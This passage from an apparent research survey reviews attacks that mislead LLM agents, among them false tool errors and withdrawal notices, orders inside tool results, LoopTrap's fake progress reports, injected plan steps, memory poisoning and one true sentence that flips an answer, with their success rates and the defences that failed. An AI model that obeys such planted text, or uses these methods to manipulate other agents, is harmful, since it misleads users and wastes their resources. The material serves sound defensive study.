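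Four defences made little consistent difference on a sample of ten tools. Companions placed first hijacked 78% of tests without a defence and 60 to 77% with one. Most of these defences look for unexpected instructions or irrelevant tools, so they can miss a companion that seems to help with the task. Li and colleagues class their attack as a form of prompt injection, and one of their techniques puts an order in the tool's description. Their figures therefore don't show how well a false claim of usefulness would work without any orders.

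### False errors and false replacements

A false error can make an agent pay twice for the same result. Suppose the agent calls tool A, which completes the task but reports a failure. If the agent concludes that A is down, it pays 5 to ask the user for something it already has. If it thinks the failure was random, it calls A again for another 2 and may book the same flight twice. Money already spent doesn't affect how the agent compares its options, so another convincing false error after the second call can have the same effect.

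Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, tested a more aggressive version. The benchmark runs real tools through MCP, with 65 user tasks in ten fields, 304 benign tools and 405 malicious ones made by modifying them. Combining these with twelve kinds of attack gives 2,000 test cases, which were run on ten models. In the false-error attack, a tool returns an error instead of its result, with a message that the agent must first take another step. This step is an unrelated harmful action, such as changing a phone number in a file or shutting down a running program.

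The false error succeeded in 39.2% of cases on average. The benchmark never tests a false error without an order attached, or the same order without a false claim, so the effect of the false error itself has to be estimated from other attacks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the attacker succeeded, for this attack and three others.

| Agent's model | False error | Tool poses as the user | Order inside a genuine result | False replacement |
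|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.3 | 65.6 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.6 | 68.6 | 0 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.9 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.9 | 91.8 | 40.0 | 93.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.2 | 63.9 | 0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.9 | 34.1 | 15.0 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0 | 7.5 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.0 | 35.1 | 0 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.1 | 43.0 | 0 | 43.8 |
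| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 30.0 | 75.0 |
| Average | 39.2 | 45.7 | 20.0 | 53.8 |

The same harmful orders succeeded slightly more often when the tool posed as the user and reported no error than when it reported a false one. The false error did better on only four of the ten models. Evidently, agents will obey orders in a tool result even when no error is reported.

The third attack comes closer to isolating the effect of the false error. An honest tool returns a file containing the information the user wanted, but an attacker has added a similar instruction to it. The agent already has its result, so it has no error to fix. This attack averaged 20.0%, about half the rate of the false error, but the comparison is misleading. The five models that scored 0 completed at most 10% of their user tasks in this test, so they may seldom have opened the file. The other five averaged 40.0%, against 48.6%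 for the false error. The gap of about nine points is a rough estimate of what the error adds. It is very uncertain because the user tasks differed and, judging by the percentages, there were only about 20 cases per model.

The false replacement is the benchmark's closest attack to a false claim that an option is unavailable. One tool returns a false message that it has been withdrawn and directs the agent to another tool, which requests the name of the agent's language model. The attack succeeds if the agent gives the name. An agent could also call the second tool without having read the false message, so the average success rate of 53.8% isn't an exact measure of how often agents believed it. When the tool they needed requested the name directly, agents gave it in 76.5% of cases.

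GPT-5 almost never obeyed the orders that came with a false error, yet it gave its name in 75.0% of the false-replacement cases. Part of the reason is that it treated naming itself as mostly harmless, and it did so 98.8% of the time when asked directly. But the redirection also fitted the user's task, unlike editing an unrelated file. A model that has learned to refuse irrelevant orders may still accept a false statement about which tool to use. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether such a statement would also lead GPT-5 to accept a worse tool.

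### A task reported as unfinished

An agent also has to decide when to stop. Let *p* be its probability that the work is already good enough, *g* the chance that one more step would fix the work if it isn't, and *c* the cost of that step. With success worth 10, another step pays if

10 × (1 − p) × g > c

Suppose *p* is really 0.95, *g* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. The extra step would gain 0.25, which is less than *c*, so the agent should stop. If a false progress report lowers the agent's estimate of *p* to 0.6, the step appears to gain 2, so the agent continues and actually loses 0.75. Further reports that hold the estimate at 0.6 make every later step look equally worthwhile. After ten steps, the agent has given up 10 to gain less than 0.5, which cancels nearly all the value of the finished task.

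In *LoopTrap*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much text of this kind prolongs an agent's work. They placed it in material that agents retrieved during 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several tools. They tested ten strategies on eight models, running each strategy five times on every task. On average, agents took 2.33 times as many steps as without an attack. The table averages the published results for the strategies in each group.

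| Group | What the added text suggests | Steps compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Progress manipulation | The work is incomplete, or another phase remains | 2.3 times |
| Cognitive bias | An authority or an expert would continue, or stopping would waste past effort | 2.4 times |
| Task structure | Each check needs another check, or the steps depend on one another in a circle | 2.1 times |
| Reward shaping | The agent is doing well and could earn a higher score | 2.5 times |

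GPT-4o-mini was the most affected, taking 3.50 times the normal number of steps, followed by Grok-4 at 3.36 times and GPT-4o at 3.08. The increase was smaller for the other models, at 2.08 times for DeepSeek-R1, 1.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.74 for Gemini 3 Pro, 1.73 for Kimi K2 Thinking and 1.31 for GLM-5. These figures come from the paper's table, but one passage in the text names GPT-4o as the most affected model and Gemini 3 Pro as the least.

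The strategies worked less well when an agent could check its own answer. Text posing as a system directive multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology tasks but by only 1.68 on maths tasks. This fits the stopping rule, because an agent that has verified its answer has a good reason to keep *p* high.

Other results don't fit the rule. It doesn't include effort already spent, yet the strategy that warned agents against wasting that effort multiplied steps by 2.55. Praise multiplied them by 2.71, the most of the ten strategies, though hearing that the work is going well should, if anything, make an agent more willing to stop. These strategies seem to work through encouragement or orders to continue, so only part of the overall increase comes from a false belief about progress. The progress-manipulation group is the closest to false information alone, but some of its text also told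 the agent to carry on.

Xu and colleagues then automated the attack with a program called LoopTrap. It first tries four short injections on trivial questions to see which kind of pressure a model responds to, then writes text for each task and revises it after each failure. The average rose to 3.57 times the normal number of steps and 3.93 times the tokens, and the maximum was 25 times the steps. Gemini 3 Pro, which had resisted the fixed text fairly well, was now the most affected at 4.31 times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least affected at 2.49.

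LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps for 86.3% of model-task combinations. A combination counted if any of 20 episodes succeeded, and each episode allowed up to three attempts, so an attacker with a single attempt would do worse. LoopTrap also uses a record of the agent's reasoning and actions to revise failed attempts, so in practice the attacker would need a similar agent to test attacks on.

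The researchers simulated the tools' results and did not measure whether the answers were right. Some of the extra steps may have improved an answer, so the real loss could be smaller than the increase in steps suggests. A limit on the number of steps would cap the loss. The circular references in POTEMKIN also wasted agents' steps, but they did so by giving agents more papers to follow, without falsely reporting progress.

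### False steps in a stored plan

For a long task, an agent may write a plan, store it and reread it before each action. The plan usually lists steps without the calculations behind them, so an agent that finds an extra step may assume it has already judged that step worth taking.

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, call the addition of such steps plan injection. They tested two open-source web agents, Browser-use and Agent-E. Browser-use consults its stored history to choose each action, while Agent-E has a planner that writes a list of subtasks and a separate component that carries them out. The attacker could add text to the stored history or plan but couldn't change the user's request, the web pages or the agent's standing instructions. An attacker might get this access if the agent keeps its memory unprotected on the user's device or with an outside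 storage company.

Browser-use accepted even crude additions to its memory. Agent-E's planner compares each step with the user's request, and it usually rejected unrelated steps. Related steps were more successful and often enough to insert an advertisement or a false conclusion. To obtain private data, Patlan and colleagues linked the user's task to the attacker's aim through a chain of steps. In a recipe search, for example, a step that looks for nearby restaurants gives the agent an apparent reason to look up the user's address.

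Plan injections succeeded up to three times as often as comparable prompt-based attacks. They bypassed two prompt-based defences that had stopped most simple injections from web pages. Chaining the steps increased success on the privacy tasks by 17.7%. Agents were most vulnerable when asked for an opinion, with the attack succeeding 94.7% of the time. This was because no fact in the agent's other material could contradict the planted conclusion.

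Agent-E's check failed on the chained steps because it tested whether each step was relevant, and each one was. Working backwards from the goal would have exposed the chain. Sending the user's address to a stranger does not help find a recipe, so an earlier step gains no value by making that possible.

A planted step is strictly speaking an instruction, but the agent follows it because it falsely believes it wrote the step itself. An attacker may not need access to the stored plan. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes comments and advertisements on ordinary web pages whose text seems to clarify the user's task and leads the agent to revise its plan. *AgentLAB* (2026) includes attacks that store false context in an agent's long-term memory, where it can affect how the agent handles a later request.

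## Accurate information arranged to mislead the agent

An adversary can sometimes change an agent's choice without lying. The operator of tool B could pay to have B preselected or listed first, or add a worse tool beside it for comparison. The operator could also send the agent three genuine records of tool A failing. Unlike an exaggerated description, which someone could in principle disprove, these methods involve only true statements.

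### Which assumption each effect breaks

In the expected-utility formula, an option's score depends only on its possible outcomes, their probabilities and values, and the cost. Reordering the options, highlighting one or preselecting it changes none of these, so it shouldn't change the choice. This assumption is called description invariance. An agent that uses the order to break an exact tie doesn't violate it.

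A decoy is an added option that is clearly worse than one of the existing options but not clearly worse than the others. Suppose someone adds tool C, which succeeds 45% of the time and costs 1.5. B beats it on both counts, while A succeeds more often but costs more. C's expected utility is only 3, so the agent should still choose A. But shoppers tend to move towards the option that clearly beats the decoy. An agent that did so would violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that adding C can't change whether the agent prefers A to B. There is little evidence on agents, but *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Bösch in which decoys influenced the product choices of agents operating a graphical interface.

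Selected facts instead change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent gives odds of 9 to 1 that A succeeds 90% of the time rather than 50%, which puts A's expected utility at 6.6. It then receives the three records of A failing. If it treats them as a random sample, each failure is five times as likely under the lower rate, so the odds fall to 0.072 to 1 and A's apparent expected utility falls to 3.3. The agent then asks the user rather than choosing A, which loses 2 in expected utility if A does succeed 90% of the time.

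The agent mistakenly uses the probability that such failures occur instead of the probability that someone would show it these records. B's operator may have searched a log of thousands of calls, which would contain three failures whichever rate was correct. The records should therefore leave the odds almost unchanged.

Defaults and highlighting can also influence an agent by changing its beliefs, because it may reasonably take a preselected option as a recommendation. An experiment has to distinguish this inference from a response to the presentation alone.

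### Defaults and suggestions in a game with known payoffs

A nudge is a change in presentation that predictably influences a choice without removing any option or greatly changing its cost. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) tested eight models on a game that psychologists had already used to study nudges in people. The player sees a table of baskets and knows how many points each type of prize is worth, but not how many of each type a basket contains. The player can reveal as many of these numbers as it wants, usually losing 2 points for each, and then picks a basket. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and none is recent.

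In one set of games, half offered a default basket that the player could accept at the start. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time when it was marked as the default and 51% of the time when it wasn't. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the marked default almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to people, at about 90%. In another set, the player received a suggested basket before looking at anything. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models took it 62 to 99% of the time.

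The highlighting test reduced the number of points needed to reveal one kind of prize from 3 to 1. The reduction is real, so an expected-utility maximiser should respond to it too. People looked first at the highlighted prize 81% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93%, but most of the models did so less often than people.

Asking the models to reason step by step changed some of their choices, and showing them examples of human play brought several closer to human behaviour, but neither removed their sensitivity to nudges.

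### Nudges in a web shop

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 80,000 trials on 17 models in a realistic online shop. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the cart. In two thirds of the trials, software between the agent and the shop added a sentence to one page, such as an expert recommendation, a best-seller claim or an offer of free shipping. The researchers supplied these sentences, so the experiment measures how agents respond to claims they can't verify, whether or not the claims are true.

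The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. Ordinary pairs differed somewhat in rating and price.

| Agent's model | Nudge, ordinary pairs | Nudge, equal rating and price | Viewed first, equal rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 | −23.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 | −47.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 62.1 | −39.5 |
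| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 | −5.1 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 | −4.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 | −12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 0.5 | 0.0 | 92.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested | Not tested |

Nudges had a much larger effect when the products had the same rating and price. Even weak evidence should settle such a choice, as with the identical tools that Faghih and colleagues tested, so the large figures in the middle column are poor evidence of irrationality. On the ordinary pairs, which are better evidence, several models responded about three times as strongly as the 30 people who made the same choices.

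Order effects are harder to justify, because the order was random. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 88.8 points even in ordinary pairs, where it could compare ratings and prices. Most of the other models leaned towards the second product when ratings were equal, whereas GPT-4.1 had favoured the first of the identical tools.

Models generally preferred the cheaper product, but the size of the saving made little difference once one product was clearly cheaper. An expected-utility maximiser would weigh the amount saved. A seller facing such agents could win the sale by pricing its product slightly below a much better one.

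Instructions about the user's preferences strongly affected the six models that received them. Expert recommendations had almost no influence on an agent told that its user distrusted them. When told that the user valued them, the agent followed them nearly every time and largely ignored price and rating. A clearly stated objective can therefore protect an agent from a nudge, although these models seemed to treat a stated preference as all-or-nothing instead of balancing it against other factors.

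### Whether more reasoning helps

In the shop experiment, o3 and GPT-5 responded less to nudges on ordinary pairs than GPT-4o did, but they differ from it in much more than reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running each of six models with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. The models were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company.

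Each of 3,600 agents bought six groceries in a simulated shop, choosing between two products each time. A third of the agents saw neutral pages, a third saw one product in each pair preselected, and a third saw one labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction. In each of the two nudged groups, the researchers nudged half the agents towards one set of products and half towards the other, so if the nudge had no effect, agents would choose the nudged product 50% of the time on average.

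Agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning. They chose the product with the satisfaction label 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it. Models differed widely, however. With reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate of keeping the preselected product fell from 84% to 48%, which is about chance, while GPT-5.4-mini's rate of choosing the labelled product rose from 91% to 99%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the labelled product every time, with and without reasoning.

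Halimeh and colleagues compare this to the distinction between automatic and reflective thinking in people. Expected utility explains it more simply. Preselection is weak evidence of a product's quality, so its influence should shrink when the agent reasons more. Customer satisfaction is better evidence, and the user had given no other criteria, so relying on it was reasonable. The label couldn't have been true of both sets of products, but no single agent saw enough to know that. If this explanation is right, more reasoning helps an agent resist manipulation of a page's layout but does little against an adversary who chooses which evidence appears there.

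### One supported sentence that overturns a correct answer

GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, correctly judged a piece of code vulnerable because text from a log could carry a malicious script into a web page. It then read the same code with an added note that one write to memory stayed within its limits. The note was accurate and had nothing to do with the script problem, but Luna now called the code safe, with a stated confidence of 0.98.

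In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this a one-relation attack, because the added sentence targets a single unstated link between the evidence and the conclusion. An attacking model identifies the links that the correct answer depends on, picks one that the source gives some reason to qualify, and writes a sentence that weakens that link without stating a different answer. The original evidence stays in place.

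The paper includes a simplified model in which each link adds something to the correct answer's lead over its rival. Let γ be that lead, d the amount one link contributes to it, and η the largest fraction of the link's strength that a supported sentence can remove. The answer can change only if

η × d > γ

The decision margin applies to answers as well as tools. If one answer leads its rival by 1 and a link contributes 2 to that lead (with other links favouring the rival), discounting that link by more than half is enough to put the rival ahead.

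Expected-utility theory normally assumes an agent that has drawn every conclusion its information implies. Such an agent would learn nothing from an added sentence that the source already implies. Real agents draw only some of these conclusions, so an adversary can influence their beliefs by choosing which one to point out.

Hu and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,000 medical abstracts, each with a yes, no or maybe question, and on 1,000 pieces of code, half of them vulnerable. Eight models were proprietary, from GPT-4.1 Nano to GPT-5.6 Terra, and ten were open-weight, from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 families. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the sentences. The table gives the average percentage of initially correct answers that the attack overturned.

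| Models and task | First sentence | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary, medicine | 18.6 | 57.8 |
| Proprietary, code | 24.1 | 51.9 |
| Open-weight, medicine | 25.8 | 66.8 |
| Open-weight, code | 60.4 | 93.1 |

The attacker tried up to ten sentences on each case, one at a time, and succeeded if any of them produced a wrong answer. Across both tasks, this best-of-ten success rate averaged 54.9% for proprietary models and 80.0% for open-weight ones. The first sentence alone succeeded about 21% of the time on proprietary models and 43% on open-weight ones. If every case were equally vulnerable and the tries were independent, a 21% chance would grow to about 91% over ten tries. The actual rate for proprietary models was only 54.9%, so nearly every sentence the attacker writes must fail on some cases.

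Ten tries also give an unstable model ten opportunities to change its answer at random. If an answer changed on a random 5% of reruns, it would change at least once in ten tries about 40% of the time. Hu and colleagues addressed this with a smaller experiment on Luna, using three tries per case. They found that the content of the sentence matters, since the attack's success rate was 26.5 percentage points higher than with a neutral restatement of the same evidence and 22 points higher than with a sentence qualifying an unimportant link.

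An outsider usually can't test sentences on the agent it wants to mislead, so a separate test, in which the attacker had to choose one sentence without seeing any response, is a better guide to the risk from a single added note. The attacker overturned 36.6% of Luna's correct medical answers and 32.0% of its correct answers on code. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the figures were 26.8% and 20.5%.

The 93.1% for open-weight models on code is less alarming than it looks because those models initially judged only 54.4% of the code correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so many of their correct answers were probably low-confidence. In the medical test, a change from "yes" to "maybe" also counted as a success, even though a true caveat might reasonably make a reader more cautious.

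Reasoning gave no general protection here either. On the medical questions, the attack succeeded more often on all five models trained for reasoning than on their ordinary counterparts. For example, it succeeded 70.6% of the time on the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 49.8% of the time on the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. On code, the two Phi models trained for reasoning were more resistant than the ordinary versions, though the attack still succeeded on them over 80% of the time. The two models in each pair also differ in other aspects of their training.

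Luna, which also served as the fact-checker, classified 88% of the successful medical sentences and 96% of the successful code sentences as supported by the source, so a few successes relied on unsupported claims. When asked to find the added item, Luna identified the right one less than 10% of the time.

### Debate between agents that share the evidence

Another possible safeguard is to have several agents discuss the answer. Hu and colleagues formed teams of Luna, Phi-4 and a DeepSeek-R1 model. They used cases that all three models had first answered correctly and in which the attack then changed Luna's answer. All three then read the evidence with the added sentence. The researchers chose equal numbers of teams whose majority was right and wrong at that point, so the error rate before the debate was 50%.

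Debate turned 23.7% of the correct teams wrong and only 4.7% of the wrong teams right, so the error rate rose from 50% to 59.5%. Those two rates are more informative than the final error rate, which depends on the artificial half-and-half mix of correct and wrong teams. If nine teams in ten had started out correct and the same rates had applied, debate would have raised the error rate from 10% to about 31%. A likely reason debate increased errors is that the agents had no separate evidence. When one agent explained why the added sentence mattered, the others could look it up and confirm that it was there.

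### True fragments that suggest a false cause

An earlier paper, *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack in which a team of language-model agents spreads the misleading evidence over many messages. A Writer drafts a story from true material that favours a false conclusion. An Editor splits it into short posts and arranges them so that one event seems to cause another. A Director rejects false posts and asks for revisions when the story isn't convincing enough. Separate fake accounts then publish the posts, and a victim agent reads them alongside ordinary ones and reports what it concludes happened.

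The material came from real tweets about six news events, including the Charlie Hebdo attack and the Germanwings crash. The team tried to make the victim believe rumours that annotators had marked as false or unverified, but it could use only tweets marked as true or as not being rumours. Proprietary models adopted the target conclusion 74.4% of the time on average, and open-weight models 70.6%. Of the 14 models, Claude 3 Haiku was the most affected, at 91.5%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 the least, at 42.4%. The others, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5, were of similar age or older.

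In tests on the Charlie Hebdo material, removing the Editor lowered the success rate from 77.0% to 69.7%. This indicates that the order of the posts contributed to the effect, but less than the choice and wording of the facts. When a single agent did all the work, the rate was only 26.8%. Prompting two small models to reason step by step made them 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to accept the false conclusion.

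The victims' reports misled other agents in turn. Hu and colleagues combined several reports on each case, either by majority vote or through an AI judge that could also read the underlying posts. These methods accepted the false conclusion more than 60% of the time.

Two features of the design make the results less clear-cut. An unverified rumour may turn out to be true, so an adopted conclusion was not necessarily an error. The Writer could also blur details with vague wording, and another language model, the Director, decided whether its posts were still true.

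### Why checking each statement fails

Hu and colleagues define the problem with two conditions. Every fragment *e* must be true, and the whole set *E* must make the false hypothesis more probable to the victim than the true one:

P(false hypothesis | E) > P(true hypothesis | E)

A fact-checker that checks each fragment separately tests only the first condition. It can make no mistakes and still approve the entire set, because nobody stated the false claim. In the log example, the false claim is that A's three failures are typical. In Luna's case, it is that safe memory use makes the code safe. In the news experiment, it is that one event caused another.

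To detect the falsehood, a checker has to state the conclusion the agent drew and test it against the evidence. This is possible in principle for the vulnerable code, because the complete code was always available. It is not enough for selected records, because B's operator left out the part of the log that contains the evidence against the agent's conclusion. The agent would have to draw its own sample, or at least ask how the sender chose the records. Monitoring how much each new item changes the agent's beliefs could flag a suspicious sentence, but an important true discovery may change them just as much.

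### Cues that rightly change a choice

Following a nudge is sometimes reasonable. In the basket game, the default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so it was a good guess for a player who had seen nothing else. Offering a default raised people's average earnings from 160.9 to 174.9 points and GPT-4o's from 162.7 to 179.5, out of a possible 183.6. Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive because they took the default more often than people did, but this didn't lower the models' average earnings.

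For each early suggestion, the game picked a basket at random and revealed the highest number in it. This information was accurate but made an ordinary basket look good. People earned about 171 points without a suggestion and 172 with one. GPT-4o earned 171.4 without one, but no model averaged more than 158.9 with an early suggestion. GPT-4o thus followed both a helpful cue and a misleading one without adequately distinguishing them.

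How often an agent follows a cue therefore doesn't show whether it is being manipulated. That depends on how well the cue predicts the outcome, which in turn depends on who controls the cue. Suppose a platform preselects one of two tools, the better tool is worth 3 more to the agent than the other, and checking which is better lowers the agent's payoff by 0.5. If the preselected tool is the better one with probability *q*, accepting it unchecked loses 3 × (1 − *q*) on average, so the agent should skip the check only if *q* is above about 0.83. A platform that preselects tools by their past results might meet that standard, but one that sells the position to the highest bidder probably won't, and the preselected option looks the same on both.

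## How one false belief affects later decisions

The harm from a false belief depends on how many later decisions rely on it. An agent that believes tool B's exaggerated success rate loses 3 in expected utility each time it calls B instead of A. It loses 30 if it makes ten such calls before learning the truth, but only 3 if it learns the truth after the first.

### The value of a series of decisions

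The Bellman equation, which is the basis of most work on sequential decisions, extends the earlier formula for an intermediate step to a whole series of steps. For an agent with a fixed policy (a rule for what to do in each situation), the value of being in situation *s* is

V(s) = R(s) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s) × V(s′)

R(s) is the immediate reward, and P(s′ | s) is the probability that the policy's action leads to situation s′. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Few language-model agents have an explicit discount factor, but the number of decisions still to come has a similar effect.

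Because V appears on both sides of the equation, an error about one situation also distorts the value of every situation that can lead to it.

### How a small error grows with the horizon

Suppose an agent has false beliefs about its environment. Its belief about each reward is wrong by at most e_R, and in any situation, the absolute errors in its probabilities for the next situation add up to at most e_P. All rewards, true or false, lie between 0 and R_max, so no situation is worth more than R_max/(1 − γ). Let D be the largest error these false beliefs cause in the value of any situation under a fixed policy.

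The false reward contributes at most e_R to D. The false probabilities move at most e_P/2 of the probability from some situations to others, because e_P counts each amount once where it leaves and once where it arrives. Moving all of the probability could change the value of the future by at most R_max/(1 − γ). The value of the next situation is itself wrong by up to D, which contributes another γD. Adding these up gives

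D ≤ e_R + γ × e_P × R_max / (2(1 − γ)) + γD

and solving for D gives

D ≤ e_R / (1 − γ) + γ × e_P × R_max / (2(1 − γ)²)

This result is the simulation lemma, which *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states in the same form. The horizon 1/(1 − γ) appears in both terms but is squared in the second. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that errors about rewards are less serious than errors about what an action leads to.

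An agent that plans with a false belief may undervalue the best plan by up to D and overvalue a worse one by up to D, so it can lose up to 2D by choosing the worse plan. This is the 2ε rule applied to whole plans instead of single actions.

For an agent with correct rewards (e_R = 0), e_P = 0.02 and R_max = 1, the bound on D is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ is 0.9, and 99 out of a possible 100 when γ is 0.99. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the horizon ten times as long and the bound 110 times as large.

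These figures are worst cases, and the second is too high even for a worst case. Suppose the agent earns 1 at every step, and someone convinces it that each step carries a 1% risk of a permanent breakdown, after which it would earn nothing. This changes two probabilities by 0.01 each, so e_P is 0.02. With γ at 0.99, the agent's future rewards are really worth 100, but it calculates 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50.3. The error is about 50, while the bound is 99, because the derivation counts the loss from a breakdown at every step even though the agent can break down only once. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0.83, close to the bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) proves a tight bound and shows that the standard bound is close to it only when the errors are very small.

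An error like this does harm only if it changes the plan. Suppose the agent could switch to safe work that yields a reward of 0.51 per step, for a total of 51. It would prefer this to its current work, which appears to be worth 50.3, and would give up almost half the reward it could have received. With γ at 0.9, the safe work would have to yield about 0.92 per step for the agent to switch, and the loss would be only 8%.

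*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves a similar bound by writing the error in a policy's value as a discounted sum of the one-step errors along the path the agent actually takes. A false belief about a situation the agent never enters adds nothing to that sum. But the false belief may be the reason the agent never enters it, in which case the agent won't discover its mistake.

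### Why some false beliefs last

An agent that overrates B keeps calling it, and each call gives the agent evidence of how often B succeeds. Suppose the agent gives odds of 9 to 1 that B succeeds 95% of the time, as claimed, rather than 50%. A failure is ten times as likely at the 50% rate, so if the first call fails, the odds drop to 0.9 to 1. B's apparent expected utility falls to about 6.1, below A's 7, and the agent returns to A. Since B really fails half the time, the agent has a 75% chance of abandoning it within two calls.

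An agent that wrongly believes A is broken gets no evidence against that belief, because it asks the user every time instead of using A. It loses 2 per decision, or 20 over ten decisions. False criticism of a tool may therefore do more damage in the long run than false praise, even though it does less damage each time.

The agent could test A occasionally. Suppose it believes there is a 20% chance that A still works as well as before and an 80% chance that A always fails. Calling A then has an expected utility of −0.2, compared with 5 for asking the user, so a test lowers the expected utility of that decision by 5.2. The test has an 18% chance of succeeding, which would show that A still works and gain the agent 2 on every later decision. Testing therefore raises total expected utility only if at least 15 more decisions follow. Having more decisions ahead increases both the total loss from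 a false belief and the agent's reason to check it.

All of this assumes that the agent can observe the outcome and that the damage stops when the belief changes. False progress reports such as LoopTrap's violate the first assumption by corrupting the feedback. The second fails if, for example, B overwrites a customer's address with a wrong one. Parcels will then keep going to the wrong place after the agent returns to A, until someone corrects the address.

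### False beliefs stored in memory

Many agents save notes and reread them during later tasks, so a false belief can outlast the conversation in which it began. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *LLM agents security duality* that persistent context can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole course of action.

An agent can also count the same evidence more than once if it stores that evidence in a note. In the earlier example, the agent thinks a status checker is right 70% of the time. One false report of an outage didn't change the agent's choice, but a second report, which it treated as independent, did. A note can have the same effect. If the agent writes "A is offline" without recording the source, and later reads the note as a separate observation, its belief that A will work falls to 0.41 and it asks the user. If the note named the checker and its reliability,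 the agent could recognise that it was reading about the same report.

#### The Belief Poisoning Attack

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared two places where an attacker could store a false belief. In its simulation, 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini divided points between pairs of recipients by choosing one of 13 splits. Split 7 was roughly neutral, and lower numbers favoured the recipient from the agent's own group. The agents favoured their own group when the other group consisted of agents, but chose splits close to 7 when they believed the other group was human.

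The attacker tries to convince an agent that the supposed humans aren't real. One version of the attack adds this claim to the agent's profile, the description of its role that it consults throughout. The other adds a short remark to every reflection the agent saves after a decision. To find effective remarks, the attacker first asks the agent to estimate how likely it is to be dealing with a human. The table gives the average split when one recipient was in the agent's group and the other was supposedly human. The columns differ in how much the supposed human lost for each point the agent's side gained.

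| Condition | Loss of 2 points | Loss of 1 point | Loss of half a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.73 | 6.72 | 6.95 |
| False profile | 6.53 | 6.38 | 6.16 |
| False remarks in memory | 6.34 | 3.05 | 2.82 |
| Both | 6.02 | 2.88 | 2.22 |
| Both, with a check on saved text | 6.89 | 6.96 | 6.70 |

The false profile influenced early decisions but its effect later faded, while the effect of the false memories persisted. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent with a false profile eventually reconsiders and again treats the other side as human. However, the attacker also edits the profile only once but adds a new remark to memory after every decision, so the experiment doesn't show that a single false memory would last. Remarks that had not gone through the search for the best wording still moved the average to 4.38 and 3.76 in the last two columns, so most of the effect didn't depend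 on that search.

The check in the last row scans text before the agent saves it and replaces unverified claims about identity with a statement of uncertainty. It removed any statistically significant bias, but it covers only one kind of claim, which its designers knew about in advance.

The attacker needs access to the agent's profile or memory, for example as the operator of a compromised platform. The planted belief concerns who receives the points, not what an action will achieve. The experiment shows that a stored belief can keep influencing choices, but it doesn't show how long an agent would keep believing a false success rate once the tool began to fail. All the recipients were simulated, so the belief that no humans were present was true in the experiment and would be false only in real use.

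#### Mistakes that the agent's own records confirm

An agent can also create misleading records without an attacker. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,350 runs of a benchmark in which agents look up values and enter them in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The agent declared the task finished in 1,074 of these runs, and in 393 of those, more than a third, the grid contained a wrong value that the agent's own records confirmed as set. The records were accurate in that the system had saved what the agent entered, but an agent that took them to mean the value was correct would have no reason to check it again.

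### Correcting the history without correcting the world

Software that shortens an agent's history, repairs it after a failure or passes it to another agent often deletes mistakes from it or does something similar. This might help stop the mistakes from spreading. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the history no longer shows an error but the outside world still contains it.

They took 319 points in these runs where Gemini 3.7 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna had entered a wrong value. They froze each run about two thirds of the way through, edited the history, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same grid. They measured recovery as the percentage of the next two or three places in the grid still needing a value that were correct at the end.

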